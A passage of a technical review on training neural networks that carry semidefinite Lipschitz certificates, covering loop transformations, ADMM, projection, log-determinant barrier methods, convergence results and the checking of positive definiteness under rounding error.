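Fixing $\Lambda$ before training makes the certificate linear in $L^2$ and the weights. In the one-neuron network with $L=1$, setting $\lambda=1$ restricts the weights to the disc $w_0^2+w_1^2\le2$, which touches the true boundary only where both weights have magnitude 1. The disc excludes $(w_0,w_1)=(4,\,0.25)$, although that network meets the bound and $\lambda=1/16$ would admit it. A fixed $\Lambda$ therefore keeps the guarantee valid but rules out many acceptable networks.

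To limit the damage, Pauli and colleagues suggested in 2020 taking $\Lambda$ from a LipSDP run on a network already trained normally or with weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights). For one neuron, LipSDP returns $\lambda=w_1^2$. The permitted region then touches the true boundary at the trained value of $w_1$, so the network can meet a smaller Lipschitz bound by shrinking $w_0$ alone.

The alternative is to treat each product $\widetilde W_i=\Lambda_{i+1}W_i$ as an unknown for every layer except the last, whose weights have no multiplier. The certificate is then linear in all its unknowns and still admits every network that some positive $\Lambda$ would certify. In the example, averaging $\lambda w_0$, $w_1$ and $\lambda$ over the two pairs and converting back gives $w_0\approx0.26$ and $w_1\approx2.13$, whose product, 0.56, is within the bound.

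In 2022, Pauli and colleagues pointed out that this substitution adds nonlinearity to the network, because its weights are now computed as $\Lambda_{i+1}^{-1}\widetilde W_i$. Gradient descent can handle this, since the loss was already nonconvex. The nonlinearity is a bigger problem for methods that pass weights between gradient descent and a solver, because the variables in the two steps are no longer linearly related.

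### The loop transformation

Control engineers have another standard device, the loop transformation. It splits each activation function into a straight line and a remainder:

$$\varphi(v)=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,v+\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2}\,\tilde\varphi(v).$$

The line's slope is the average of the two limits, and the remainder $\tilde\varphi$ has slopes between $-1$ and 1. For ReLU, the line is $v/2$ and the remainder is the absolute value. The network computes the same function, but the lines are now in its linear part. With $z=\tilde\varphi(v)$, the neuron's quadratic constraint becomes $\Delta z^2\le\Delta v^2$, which has no term mixing input and output. For slopes between 0 and 1, this is the old constraint multiplied by four, so the certificate is just as tight.

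Let $\tilde N$ be the matrix that maps the changes $(\Delta x,\Delta z)$ to $(\Delta v,\Delta f)$. The certificate then reads

$$\begin{bmatrix}L^2I&0\\0&\Lambda\end{bmatrix}-\tilde N^\top\begin{bmatrix}\Lambda&0\\0&I\end{bmatrix}\tilde N\succeq0 .$$

A Schur complement removes the square of $\tilde N$ but introduces $\Lambda^{-1}$ next to $\Lambda$. Multiplying the second block row and the second block column by $\Lambda^{-1}$ leaves only the inverse, and with $Q=\Lambda^{-1}$ the result is

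$$\begin{bmatrix}L^2I&0&K_1^\top&K_3^\top\\0&Q&K_2^\top&K_4^\top\\K_1&K_2&Q&0\\K_3&K_4&0&I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 ,\qquad
\begin{bmatrix}K_1&K_2\\K_3&K_4\end{bmatrix}=\tilde N\begin{bmatrix}I&0\\0&Q\end{bmatrix}.$$

This is linear in $L^2$, $Q$ and the four blocks of $K$, and it holds for any slope limits. The earlier formulation required $\alpha=0$.

The difficulty returns on the way back to the weights. For one hidden layer and slopes between 0 and 1,

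$$\tilde N=\begin{bmatrix}W_0&0\\ \tfrac12W_1W_0&\tfrac12W_1\end{bmatrix}.$$

One of the four blocks has to be zero, and another has to be half the product of the two weight matrices. The matrix inequality imposes neither condition, so a solver can return blocks that don't correspond to any feedforward network. Recurrent networks can avoid this problem. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) uses a recurrent controller with enough free matrices that every transformed controller corresponds to exactly one original.

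### Training on a dual bound

Raghunathan and colleagues' 2018 method trains networks with one hidden layer without running a semidefinite solver during training. The attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $f$ be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so the attack succeeds when $f$ is positive. The attack can increase $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest sum of absolute gradient entries at any nearby input. The gradient is $W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $W$ holds the hidden layer's weights, $v$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights, and $s$ holds the neurons' slopes, each between 0 and 1.

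Finding the exact worst slopes resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. An adaptation of MAXCUT's well-known semidefinite relaxation bounds the growth of $f$ by $\varepsilon/4$ times the maximum of $\langle M,P\rangle$ over all $P\succeq0$ with diagonal entries of at most 1. The $D\times D$ matrix $M$ is built from $W$ and $v$, and $\langle M,P\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $M$ and $P$.

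Solving this program at every training step would take too long, so they used its dual, a minimisation with the same optimal value:

$$\max_P\,\langle M,P\rangle=\min_{c}\ D\,\lambda_{\max}^+\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_i\max(c_i,0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}^+$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Every vector $c$ gives a valid upper bound. To see this, split $\langle M,P\rangle$ into $\langle M-\mathrm{diag}(c),P\rangle+\sum_ic_iP_{ii}$. The first part is at most $\lambda_{\max}^+$ times the trace of $P$, which cannot exceed $D$, and the second is at most the sum of the positive $c_i$.

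Gradient descent can therefore adjust $c$ together with the weights, and even a poor $c$ gives a valid bound. The entries of $c$ are subtracted from $M$ and never multiply the weights. Each gradient requires one leading eigenvector per pair of classes, which an iterative method finds quickly. MNIST has 45 pairs, but each training step used only the nine that involve one randomly chosen class. Solving the semidefinite programs exactly after training took about ten minutes per pair, or roughly eight hours per network, and hardly improved the certificates.

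Training against a certificate also fits the network to that certificate. Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite bound limits their network's error under attack to 35%, but a competing bound by Kolter and Wong, based on linear programs, gives a limit of 99% for the same network. For a network trained with the linear bound, that bound limits the error to 26%, while the semidefinite bound gives 93%. An attack produced only 15% error on the first network and 22% on the second, so the high limits reflect loose bounds rather than fragile networks. Raghunathan and colleagues later reduced this dependence with a second relaxation, which gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to it.

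### Splitting the problem with ADMM

In 2020, Pauli and colleagues put a semidefinite solver inside the training loop for networks of any depth. They fixed $\Lambda$ and used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives the loss and the certificate separate copies of the weights, $W$ and $\bar W$:

$$\min_{W,\bar W,L^2}\ \mathcal L(W)+\mu L^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(L^2,\bar W)\succeq0,\quad W=\bar W .$$

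The constant $\mu$ sets how much a lower bound is worth relative to a better fit. A further set of numbers, $Y$, accumulates the disagreement between the copies, and a constant $\eta$ controls how strongly they attract each other. Each round consists of three steps:

1. The loss step lowers $\mathcal L(W)+\langle Y,W-\bar W\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\|W-\bar W\|^2$ over $W$ by ordinary gradient descent, ignoring the matrix inequality.
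2. The semidefinite step minimises $\mu L^2+\langle Y,W-\bar W\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\|W-\bar W\|^2$ over $L^2$ and $\bar W$, subject to the matrix inequality. This problem is convex, and the solver finds its optimum.
3. The dual update adds $\eta(W-\bar W)$ to $Y$, which makes a persistent disagreement more expensive in the next round.

To enforce a bound chosen in advance, one fixes $L$ and drops the term $\mu L^2$.

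The guarantee covers only $\bar W$. The weights $W$ from the loss step may violate the bound until the two copies agree. If training stops before then, the deployed network has to use $\bar W$ with the biases from the loss step, since the certificate doesn't depend on the biases. Accuracy also has to be measured on this network, because the loss step optimised $W$ rather than $\bar W$.

There is also no proof that the copies will eventually agree. Pauli and colleagues note that gradient descent almost surely reaches a local minimum in the loss step and that the semidefinite step has a unique solution, but this doesn't guarantee that alternating between the two steps converges when the loss is non-convex. They advise training the network without the constraint first, so that ADMM needs only a few rounds to refine it.

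They tested the version with the $L^2$ term on two tasks, with tanh neurons throughout. The first was to sort points in the plane into three classes, using two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The second was MNIST, with images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels and one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They tuned the constants so that weight decay and ADMM would reach similar bounds.

| Task | Training | Cross-entropy loss | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Time |
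|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | ordinary | 0.07 | 88.66% | 242 | 12.6 s |
| Plane | weight decay | 0.27 | 86.10% | 69.5 | 16.9 s |
| Plane | ADMM | 0.22 | 90.56% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.09 | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56.4 s |
| MNIST | weight decay | 0.26 | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57.4 s |
| MNIST | ADMM | 0.20 | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

On MNIST, ADMM reduced the bound by a factor of 11 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, whereas weight decay lowered accuracy by six points for a similar bound. But training with ADMM took 45 times as long. On the two-dimensional data, ADMM raised accuracy, which Pauli and colleagues attribute to overfitting in the ordinary network.

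When Pauli and colleagues reran the original ADMM code for their 2022 comparison, MNIST accuracy fell from 96.2% to 88.3% at an average bound of 7.8, and training took 104 times as long as without the constraint. The good accuracy reported in 2020 evidently depends on the setup.

### Projecting after every step

Projected gradient descent needs no second copy. It takes an ordinary gradient step to some weights $W'$ and then replaces them with the nearest permitted ones:

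$$\min_W\ \|W-W'\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(W)\succeq0 .$$

With fixed multipliers, this projection is again a semidefinite program. Every network it returns satisfies the constraint, so training can stop at any point. Projection also works with substituted variables. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) projects an auxiliary matrix and the product of the controller with that matrix, then recovers the controller at the end by inverting the matrix.

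The multipliers can also change from one projection to the next. After the loop transformation, the stability condition used by Gu and colleagues still contains the inverse of the unknown matrix $Q$, so they replaced it with a linear expression that never exceeds it:

$$Q^{-1}\succeq2\bar\Lambda-\bar\Lambda Q\bar\Lambda ,$$

where $\bar\Lambda$ is the value of $Q^{-1}$ from the previous projection. (For single numbers this follows from $(1-\bar\lambda q)^2\ge0$.) The new condition is stricter than the original, so the guarantee survives. The two sides are equal at the previous solution, which therefore remains feasible, and the solver always has at least one point to return. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) alternates in a similar way between a reinforcement learning step and a projection.

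In their 2022 comparison, Pauli and colleagues trained 20 networks per method on a three-class problem in the plane, with a required bound of 50. Ordinary training gave an average bound of 10,780 and an accuracy of 86.8%. Projection reached 90.2% accuracy and took 7.35 times as long as ordinary training, while ADMM reached 85.1% and took 79 times as long. The barrier method, which calls no solver, took little longer than ordinary training.

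ADMM was slower than projection, even though it calls the solver only once per round and projection calls it after every gradient step. The 2020 timings suggest that this is because ADMM repeats the loss minimisation in every round. For the small network in the plane, a loss step took 41 seconds and a semidefinite step 0.63 seconds, so nearly all the time went into minimising the loss.

The solver's running time becomes a problem as networks grow. The MNIST network has about 10,300 weights, compared with 150 for the network that classifies points in the plane. Its loss step took nine times as long, but its semidefinite step took 176 times as long, or 111 seconds. Such solvers' running time generally grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. In a fully connected network, the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of their width. Doubling the width therefore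 quadruples the unknowns and, by this rule, multiplies the solver's time by 64. When Pauli and colleagues enlarged their networks in 2022, training time grew by orders of magnitude more with projection than with ordinary or barrier training.

### Lip-Loop

The loop transformation avoids fixing $\Lambda$, but a usable method must also ensure that the solver's answer corresponds to a network. An early paper, *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications* (ul Abdeen, Yin and colleagues, 2022), looked for networks that map given input ellipses into given output ellipses. Its method solves a transformed matrix inequality and then computes the weights from the solution. The paper states that transformed and original weights correspond one to one for a single hidden layer. This is true of matrices with the structure shown above, but its published semidefinite program does not enforce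 that structure, so a solution is not guaranteed to correspond to a network.

Their experiments were small, with two inputs, two outputs and no training data to fit. A network with ten hidden neurons had to satisfy constraints defined by two pairs of ellipses, and its outputs met them for all 500 random test inputs. They also show a successful attempt with three pairs and five neurons.

Lip-Loop, which ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin introduced in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, adds the missing link as an equation. Let $N$ stand for the original weights and $F(N)$ for the transformed matrix $\tilde N$ they produce. The training problem is

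$$\min_{N,Q,K,L^2}\ \mathcal L(N)+\mu L^2\quad\text{subject to the inequality in }(L^2,Q,K)\ \text{and}\quad F(N)\begin{bmatrix}I&0\\0&Q\end{bmatrix}=K .$$

ADMM then proceeds much as before. Gradient descent updates $N$, the solver updates $L^2$, $Q$ and $K$, and the dual update penalises any remaining mismatch in the equation. Training stops when the mismatch falls below a chosen tolerance. The multipliers now adapt along with the weights. However, the equation connecting the two halves is no longer linear, and ul Abdeen and his co-authors say convergence is not guaranteed.

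The paper slightly overstates the guarantee by treating any converged solution as certified, because the inequality holds for $K$, and the network's weights match $K$ only up to the tolerance. In the 2020 scheme one could deploy the certified copy instead, but here $K$ may not correspond to any feedforward network. Running LipSDP on the final weights would determine whether the network itself can be certified.

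A global bound for tanh can improve only through the adaptable multipliers, although the paper also presents the freedom to use other slope limits as an advantage for tanh. Leaky ReLU, whose slope is positive everywhere, would benefit from both.

| Training | Plane: accuracy | Plane: bound | MNIST: accuracy | MNIST: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 339.1 | 96.5% | 140.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.5% | 56.7 | 90.4% | 15.3 |
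| ADMM, fixed $\Lambda$ | 88.7% | 49.4 | 96.3% | 13.2 |
| Barrier, free $\Lambda$ | 90.4% | 42.8 | 97.2% | 16.9 |
| Lip-Loop | 91.2% | 35.2 | 97.1% | 9.8 |

In the plane, Lip-Loop has the lowest bound in the table and the best accuracy of the constrained networks, though it is almost five points less accurate than ordinary training. On MNIST its bound is again the lowest, but the barrier method is 0.1 points more accurate, so the claim that Lip-Loop outperforms every baseline there holds only for the bound. Comparing accuracies at one common bound would be more informative. The ADMM baseline also does worse here than in the 2020 paper, which reported 96.45% accuracy with a bound of 8.74, lower than Lip-Loop's 9.8. The networks may differ, so these two results don't show which method is better.

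The table gives no training times for Lip-Loop. Its solver has to compute every entry of $K$, including blocks that are zero in an actual network, and the number of entries is roughly the square of the number of neurons. For larger networks, the same paper replaces the joint semidefinite program with a separate penalty for each layer.

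## The log-determinant barrier method

A barrier method adds a term to the loss that grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the set that satisfies the certificate. Ordinary gradient descent then tends to stay inside this set without a semidefinite solver. A solver would find the best weights in the set every time it ran, but training takes thousands of small steps, and the weights only have to satisfy the certificate after each one.

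### Interior-point methods

The idea comes from interior-point methods, the algorithms inside most semidefinite solvers. As *Following a Unique Path* (2026) explains, these methods remove the hard constraint and put a function in the objective that keeps the inequality strict. For a constraint $F(y)\succeq0$ the usual choice is $-\log\det F(y)$. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, which are all positive inside the feasible set. At the edge one of them reaches zero, so the determinant does too, and $-\log\det$ grows to infinity. To minimise $c^\top y$ under the constraint, the method therefore solves

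$$\min_y\ c^\top y-\rho\,\log\det F(y)$$

for smaller and smaller values of the barrier weight $\rho>0$.

For example, minimising $-y$ subject to $1-y\ge0$ gives $y=1$. With the barrier, the objective becomes $-y-\rho\log(1-y)$, and its minimum is at $y=1-\rho$, which moves towards the true solution as $\rho$ decreases. In general, for a linear objective $c^\top y$ and an $n\times n$ matrix, the objective value at the barrier problem's minimiser is at most $n\rho$ above the optimum. The minimisers for all values of $\rho$ form a curve called the central path. This curve approaches the solution but doesn't include it, because the matrix there is almost always singular, which would make the logarithm undefined.

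A solver typically starts well inside the feasible set with a large $\rho$, then alternates between lowering $\rho$ and approximately solving the new problem with Newton's method, which uses second derivatives as well as the gradient. This is efficient because $-\log\det$ is self-concordant, meaning that its curvature changes slowly enough for each Newton step to be reliable. According to *Lectures on optimization* (2026), the number of iterations grows roughly with the square root of the matrix size $n$. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) constructs a different barrier, for which the number of iterations grows with the square root of the number of unknowns instead. That barrier helps when the unknowns are few and the matrix is large, but neural networks have many unknowns and a comparatively small matrix. The larger MNIST network discussed below has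 22,900 weights and a certificate matrix of size 336, so the log-determinant barrier remains the better choice.

### The training loop

In 2022, Pauli and colleagues replaced the linear objective with the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\kappa}\ \mathcal L(f_\theta)-\sum_j\rho_j\log\det M_j(\theta,\kappa).$$

Any gradient-based optimiser can work on this objective. For a single unknown $p$, which may be a weight or a multiplier, the barrier contributes through

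$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\log\det M=\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(M^{-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial p}\Big).$$

Near the edge of the permitted set $M$ is almost singular, the entries of $M^{-1}$ are large, and the barrier pushes back strongly.

The formula only requires $M$ to be differentiable in the unknowns, whereas a semidefinite solver requires it to be linear in them. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the multipliers and the weights at the same time, even though the certificate contains products of the two. Pauli and colleagues call this the bilinear barrier method, and they call the version with fixed multipliers the linear barrier method.

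Training proceeds as follows:

1. Choose positive multipliers and small weights. If all weights were zero, the Lipschitz certificate would have only the blocks $L^2I$, $2\Lambda_i$ and $I$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it would be positive definite. Sufficiently small weights keep it so.
2. Compute the Cholesky factorisation $M=CC^\top$, where $C$ is lower triangular with positive diagonal entries, and obtain $M^{-1}$ from it.
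3. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of training examples, add the barrier's gradient, and take a step.
4. Attempt the Cholesky factorisation of the new $M$. It exists exactly when $M$ is positive definite, so success means that the new weights satisfy the certificate.
5. If the factorisation fails, shorten the step and try again.
6. From time to time, lower $\rho$.

The test in step 4 needs no extra computation when it succeeds, since the next gradient uses the same factor. Checking only that the determinant is positive would not be enough, because a matrix with two negative eigenvalues also has a positive determinant. A step that is too long can therefore leave the region where $M$ is positive definite and land where $\log\det M$ is still finite.

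Starting with small weights works only for properties such as a Lipschitz bound, which any network with small enough weights satisfies. For other linear matrix inequalities, Pauli and colleagues suggest solving one semidefinite program to move the initial weights into the feasible set. If the inequality is nonlinear, finding a feasible starting point can be hard.

Barrier methods avoid failed steps mainly by keeping the step size small and decreasing it during training. In 2020, Revay and colleagues used backtracking, which shortens each step until the constraint holds. They trained their recurrent networks with an initial learning rate of 0.001 and added a barrier $-\rho\log\lambda_j$ for each multiplier. Whenever performance on validation data did not improve for ten epochs (passes through the training data), they divided $\rho$ by ten and cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value.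 Training ended when $\rho$ reached $10^{-7}$. The barrier and the backtracking made each epoch take twice as long as for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network without the constraint.

Both groups used Adam, which weakens the barrier's protection because it divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. Adam's steps are roughly the same length whether the gradient is large or small, so a steep barrier changes their direction more than their length. The running average also keeps some of the direction of earlier steps, which may have pointed towards the edge. With such an optimiser, the barrier makes violations rarer, but the Cholesky test is still needed to detect the rest.

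### An example with one hidden neuron

Take again the network with a single hidden neuron from the previous section, now written $f(x)=v\,\varphi(wx+b)$, and require a Lipschitz bound of $L=2$. At $w=v=1$ and $\lambda=2$ the certificate matrix and its inverse are

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}L^2&-\lambda w&0\\-\lambda w&2\lambda&-v\\0&-v&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}4&-2&0\\-2&4&-1\\0&-1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad
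M^{-1}=\frac18\begin{bmatrix}3&2&2\\2&4&4\\2&4&12\end{bmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $L^2(2\lambda-v^2)-\lambda^2w^2=8$. The weight $w$ occurs in two entries, each time as $-\lambda w$, so the derivative of $\log\det M$ with respect to $w$ is $2\cdot(-2)\cdot\frac28=-1$. The derivative with respect to $v$ is $2\cdot(-1)\cdot\frac48=-1$. The multiplier $\lambda$ occurs in three entries, and its derivative is $2\cdot\frac48-2\cdot\frac28=0.5$. Since the objective contains $-\rho\log\det M$, gradient descent on the barrier shrinks both weights and raises $\lambda$.

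If the loss pulls the weights up to $w=v=1.4$ while $\lambda$ stays at 2, the determinant falls to 0.32. The derivative for each weight becomes $-35$, and the one for $\lambda$ is again 0.5. With $\rho=0.01$, the barrier pushes each weight back with a force of 0.35, and the weights stay put if the loss pulls equally hard the other way. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.001 reduces the force to 0.035, so the weights move closer to the edge.

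For $\lambda=2$ the matrix is positive definite exactly when $w^2+v^2<4$. Suppose the next step would raise both weights from 1.4 to 1.5. The sum of squares would be 4.5, so the Cholesky factorisation would fail. Halving the step once gives 1.45 and halving it again gives 1.425, which both fail too. A third halving gives 1.4125, where the sum is 3.99 and the factorisation succeeds.

The previous section showed that fixed multipliers exclude some valid networks, and the same can happen with this test. At $w=v=1.4$ the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.96, so the bound of 2 holds. The test confirms this bound with $\lambda=2$, but with $\lambda=1$ the determinant is $-1.8$ and the test fails. Only values of $\lambda$ between about 1.63 and 2.45 certify this network, and the bilinear version can move $\lambda$ into that range as the weights grow.

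With free multipliers, the training objective can fall without limit while the network's function stays the same. For ReLU, dividing $w$ and $b$ by a positive number $s$ and multiplying $v$ by $s$ leaves the function unchanged. If $\lambda$ is also multiplied by $s^2$, the determinant grows by a factor of $s^2$, so increasing $s$ keeps lowering the objective. Doubling $s$ lowers it by only about $1.4\rho$, and a small penalty on large multipliers removes the effect. It still matters for convergence proofs, which usually assume that the objective is bounded below.

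### The experiments of 2022

Pauli and colleagues tested the method on the same kinds of task as in 2020, again with tanh neurons. The networks that classify points in the plane had to meet a Lipschitz bound of 50. For MNIST they used larger networks than before, with hidden layers of 100 and 30 neurons, and required a bound of 20. The results are averages over 20 networks with different initial weights. Training times are relative to ordinary training in the same software.

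| Task | Training | Mean bound | Largest bound | Test accuracy | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | ordinary | 10,780 | 28,197 | 86.8% | 1 |
| Plane | projection | 48.3 | 49.5 | 90.2% | 7.35 |
| Plane | ADMM | 46.1 | 49.1 | 85.1% | 78.7 |
| Plane | barrier, free multipliers | 43.9 | 44.7 | 90.3% | 1.15 |
| Plane | barrier, fixed multipliers | 48.0 | 48.1 | 90.4% | 1.30 |
| MNIST | ordinary | 597 | 639 | 97.8% | 1 |
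| MNIST | barrier, free multipliers | 16.7 | 16.8 | 98.2% | 1.74 |
| MNIST (2020 code) | ordinary | 999 | 1,001 | 96.2% | 1 |
| MNIST (2020 code) | ADMM | 7.8 | 7.8 | 88.3% | 104.4 |

On the two-dimensional task, both barrier versions met the bound in every run and matched the accuracy of projection in less than a fifth of the time. Free multipliers brought no visible benefit. Networks trained with them ended further below the bound of 50 but were no more accurate than those with fixed multipliers. On a task this small, the weights evidently had enough freedom even with fixed multipliers. All three methods that reached about 90% accuracy beat ordinary training, so the constraint probably reduced overfitting.

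On MNIST, the barrier method was far faster than ADMM. Each method's training time is measured relative to ordinary training in the same software, TensorFlow for the barrier method and PyTorch for ADMM, so the two are roughly comparable.

The barrier networks' 98.2% accuracy and the ADMM networks' 88.3% are not comparable. The ADMM networks ended with a bound of 7.8, compared with 16.7 for the barrier networks, and a tighter bound generally lowers accuracy. The networks also differed. The 2020 code's published MNIST experiment used a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, and networks trained with that code were 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the others even without a constraint. The share of the ten-point gap due to the training method is therefore unknown.

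### Is there a proof of convergence?

Training uses the barrier from interior-point methods but few of the features that make those methods provably efficient. An interior-point solver minimises a linear function over a convex set, follows the central path closely, and uses second derivatives. For the MNIST network with 22,900 weights, the matrix of second derivatives would have over 500 million entries. Training therefore uses only the gradient and estimates it from a batch of examples, so every step contains random error. The loss is not convex, and with free multipliers the permitted set isn't either. There is no proof that this procedure converges, and the bound of $n\rho$ on the distance from the optimum no longer applies.

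If the final weights and multipliers pass the test, the Lipschitz bound holds for the finished network, whether or not the optimiser converged. Poor convergence would show up as lower accuracy. A convergence proof would still be useful, because a designer could then tell whether a disappointing fit is due to the constraint or to the optimiser.

The closest result so far is by He and Deng (2024), in *Stochastic interior-point methods for smooth conic optimization with applications*. Their theory allows a nonconvex loss and noisy gradients, and it covers matrix constraints. The unknown $X$ must be positive semidefinite and satisfy linear equations. The main idea is to measure the length of a step $V$ relative to the current matrix:

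$$\|V\|_X=\big\|X^{-1/2}\,V\,X^{-1/2}\big\|_F ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Any step with $\|V\|_X<1$ stays inside the feasible set. To see this, write

$$X+V=X^{1/2}\big(I+X^{-1/2}VX^{-1/2}\big)X^{1/2}.$$

If the length is below 1, all eigenvalues of $X^{-1/2}VX^{-1/2}$ lie between $-1$ and 1, so the matrix in brackets is positive definite, and $X+V$ is too. He and Deng choose every step so that this length is below 1, and their method never needs to test or shorten a step.

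In the one-neuron example with $\lambda=2$, this rule is very accurate. From $w=v=1$, it allows both weights to grow by up to 0.408, and the edge is 0.414 away. From $w=v=1.4$, it allows 0.0142, which matches the true distance to three significant figures.

Near the edge, a plain gradient step would often be too long in one direction and needlessly short in others, so He and Deng also change the step's direction. Leaving aside the linear equations, they multiply the gradient $G$ on both sides by the current matrix $X$ to get $XGX$. This shortens the step in directions where $X$ has small eigenvalues and the edge is therefore close.

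The log-determinant barrier method provably finds a nearly stationary point, where no small permitted change would noticeably lower the loss. With ordinary momentum and one training example per step, the number of steps grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Another form of momentum, which needs a stronger smoothness assumption, reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Up to logarithmic factors, these rates match the best known ones for training without constraints. The guarantee holds in expectation for an iterate drawn at random from the second half of the run and doesn't cover the last iterate.

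For fixed multipliers, Lipschitz training nearly fits this framework. The weights then appear at known positions in $M$, up to constant factors, and every other entry has a prescribed value, so the constraint requires $M$ to be positive semidefinite and satisfy linear equations. The activation function has to be smooth, which allows tanh but not ReLU, and the biases would need separate bounds because they don't appear in $M$. Each step would take a lot of computation, however. The MNIST certificate has about 34,000 prescribed entries, and each step would have to solve a linear system with that many equations, unless one finds a way to exploit its structure.

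When the multipliers are free, making the constraint linear requires using the products $\Lambda_{i+1}W_i$ as unknowns instead of the weights. The objective then has no lower bound, for the reason seen in the one-neuron example, which violates one of He and Deng's assumptions. They suggest adding a small multiple of the squared unknowns in such cases, which would restore the bound. One would still have to show that the loss is smooth enough in the new unknowns, since recovering the weights means dividing by multipliers that may be close to zero.

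He and Deng did not test the method on neural networks. In one experiment, they learned several regression tasks together with a matrix describing how the tasks are related. With ten tasks and 200 examples per task, their best variant reduced the objective to 28% of its starting value, compared with 40% for the usual method of optimising the matrix and the models in turn. In a clustering experiment, the matrices had up to 500 rows, and the noisy versions did about as well as one that used the full gradient.

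Two other recent results do not cover matrix constraints. Dimitrieski, Cao and Ebenbauer (2025), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Constrained Optimization based on Adaptive Relaxed Barrier Functions*, replace the logarithm near the edge of the feasible set with a quadratic function that is also defined outside it, so gradient descent can cross the edge and return without any test or backtracking. They prove convergence with probability one to the minimiser of the relaxed problem, which is close to the true solution if the relaxation is small. The proof assumes a strongly convex objective, which a neural network's loss is not. It also assumes linear scalar constraints, whereas $M\succeq0$ stands for infinitely many scalar inequalities, $x^\top Mx\ge0$ for each vector $x$. The relaxation also loses a major advantage of the ordinary barrier, because the weights may violate the constraint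 when training stops.

Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, consider nonconvex scalar constraints that depend on data, such as a limit on the difference in average loss between demographic groups. With up to 9,900 constraints, their method's epochs took at most 1.3 times as long as those of regularised Adam. But they prove convergence only to stationary points of a modified problem, which are not guaranteed to satisfy the constraints. They also give an example with a single ReLU neuron in which their method and two competitors never reach the feasible set. The neuron is inactive for all the data, so the gradients of both the loss and the constraint are zero and the weights never change.

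Training under a matrix certificate avoids both difficulties. The matrix $M$ depends only on the weights and multipliers, so the optimiser can compute it without sampling error. Training also starts inside the feasible set, and an inactive neuron still affects the certificate. In the one-neuron example, the barrier's derivative with respect to $w$ is nonzero whenever $w \neq 0$, whatever the data.

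### Ill-conditioning and rounding errors

As $\rho$ falls, the weights move towards the edge and $M$ becomes harder to invert accurately. The condition number of $M$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, measures this difficulty. In the one-neuron example with $\lambda=2$, it is 11 at $w=v=1$, about 300 at $w=v=1.4$, and about 320,000 at $w=v=1.4142$, just inside the edge at $\sqrt2$.

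*On Floating Point Errors in Cholesky* (Demmel, 1989) summarises the usual analysis, which bounds the relative error in solving a linear system by Cholesky factorisation at roughly the condition number times the machine's rounding error. Deep learning software normally stores numbers in 32 bits, with a rounding error of about $6\cdot10^{-8}$, so at a condition number of 320,000 the barrier's gradient could have errors of up to about 2%. With 64-bit numbers, the errors would be below one part in ten billion.

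Demmel shows that the error depends on the condition number after rescaling the matrix so that its diagonal entries are all 1. Multipliers of very different sizes can therefore give $M$ a large condition number without causing much error. Rescaling cannot remove the ill-conditioning that comes from being close to the edge of the feasible set.

A small error in the gradient only makes training slightly less efficient, but an error in the final test could produce a false certificate. When a Cholesky factorisation succeeds in floating-point arithmetic, the computed factor belongs to a matrix slightly different from $M$, which may be positive definite even if $M$ has a slightly negative eigenvalue. Up to a small constant, the difference between the two matrices is at most $n^2$ times the rounding error times the size of $M$. For the MNIST certificate with $n=336$, this gives 0.7% of the size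 of $M$ in 32-bit arithmetic and about $10^{-11}$ of it in 64-bit arithmetic. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

One can guard against this by subtracting a number larger than any possible rounding error from the diagonal of $M$ before attempting the factorisation. If the factorisation succeeds, $M$ is positive definite. *Verification of Positive Definiteness* (Rump, 2006) gives a rigorous criterion of this kind that requires only ordinary floating-point operations and a single Cholesky factorisation. The check is fast enough to run once at the end of training, whatever precision the training used.

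Barrier training usually leaves room for such a margin, because a positive $\rho$ keeps the weights away from the edge of the feasible set. The MNIST networks had to meet a bound of 20 and ended at 16.7. Claiming the smaller number takes more care, because LipSDP finds the smallest bound that the certificate allows. Its solution therefore lies on the edge, and a solver reaches it only up to a tolerance. Raising the bound slightly, say from 16.70 to 16.71, and then running the rigorous test with the solver's multipliers gives a sound result.

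The test must also use the weights of the deployed network. If an engineer trains with 64-bit numbers and then stores the weights with fewer bits, the rounded weights define a different network, which needs its own test. Even then, the certificate describes the network in exact arithmetic, and the Lipschitz bound doesn't include the small rounding errors that a computer adds to every output.

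## Making the constraint affordable for deep and convolutional networks

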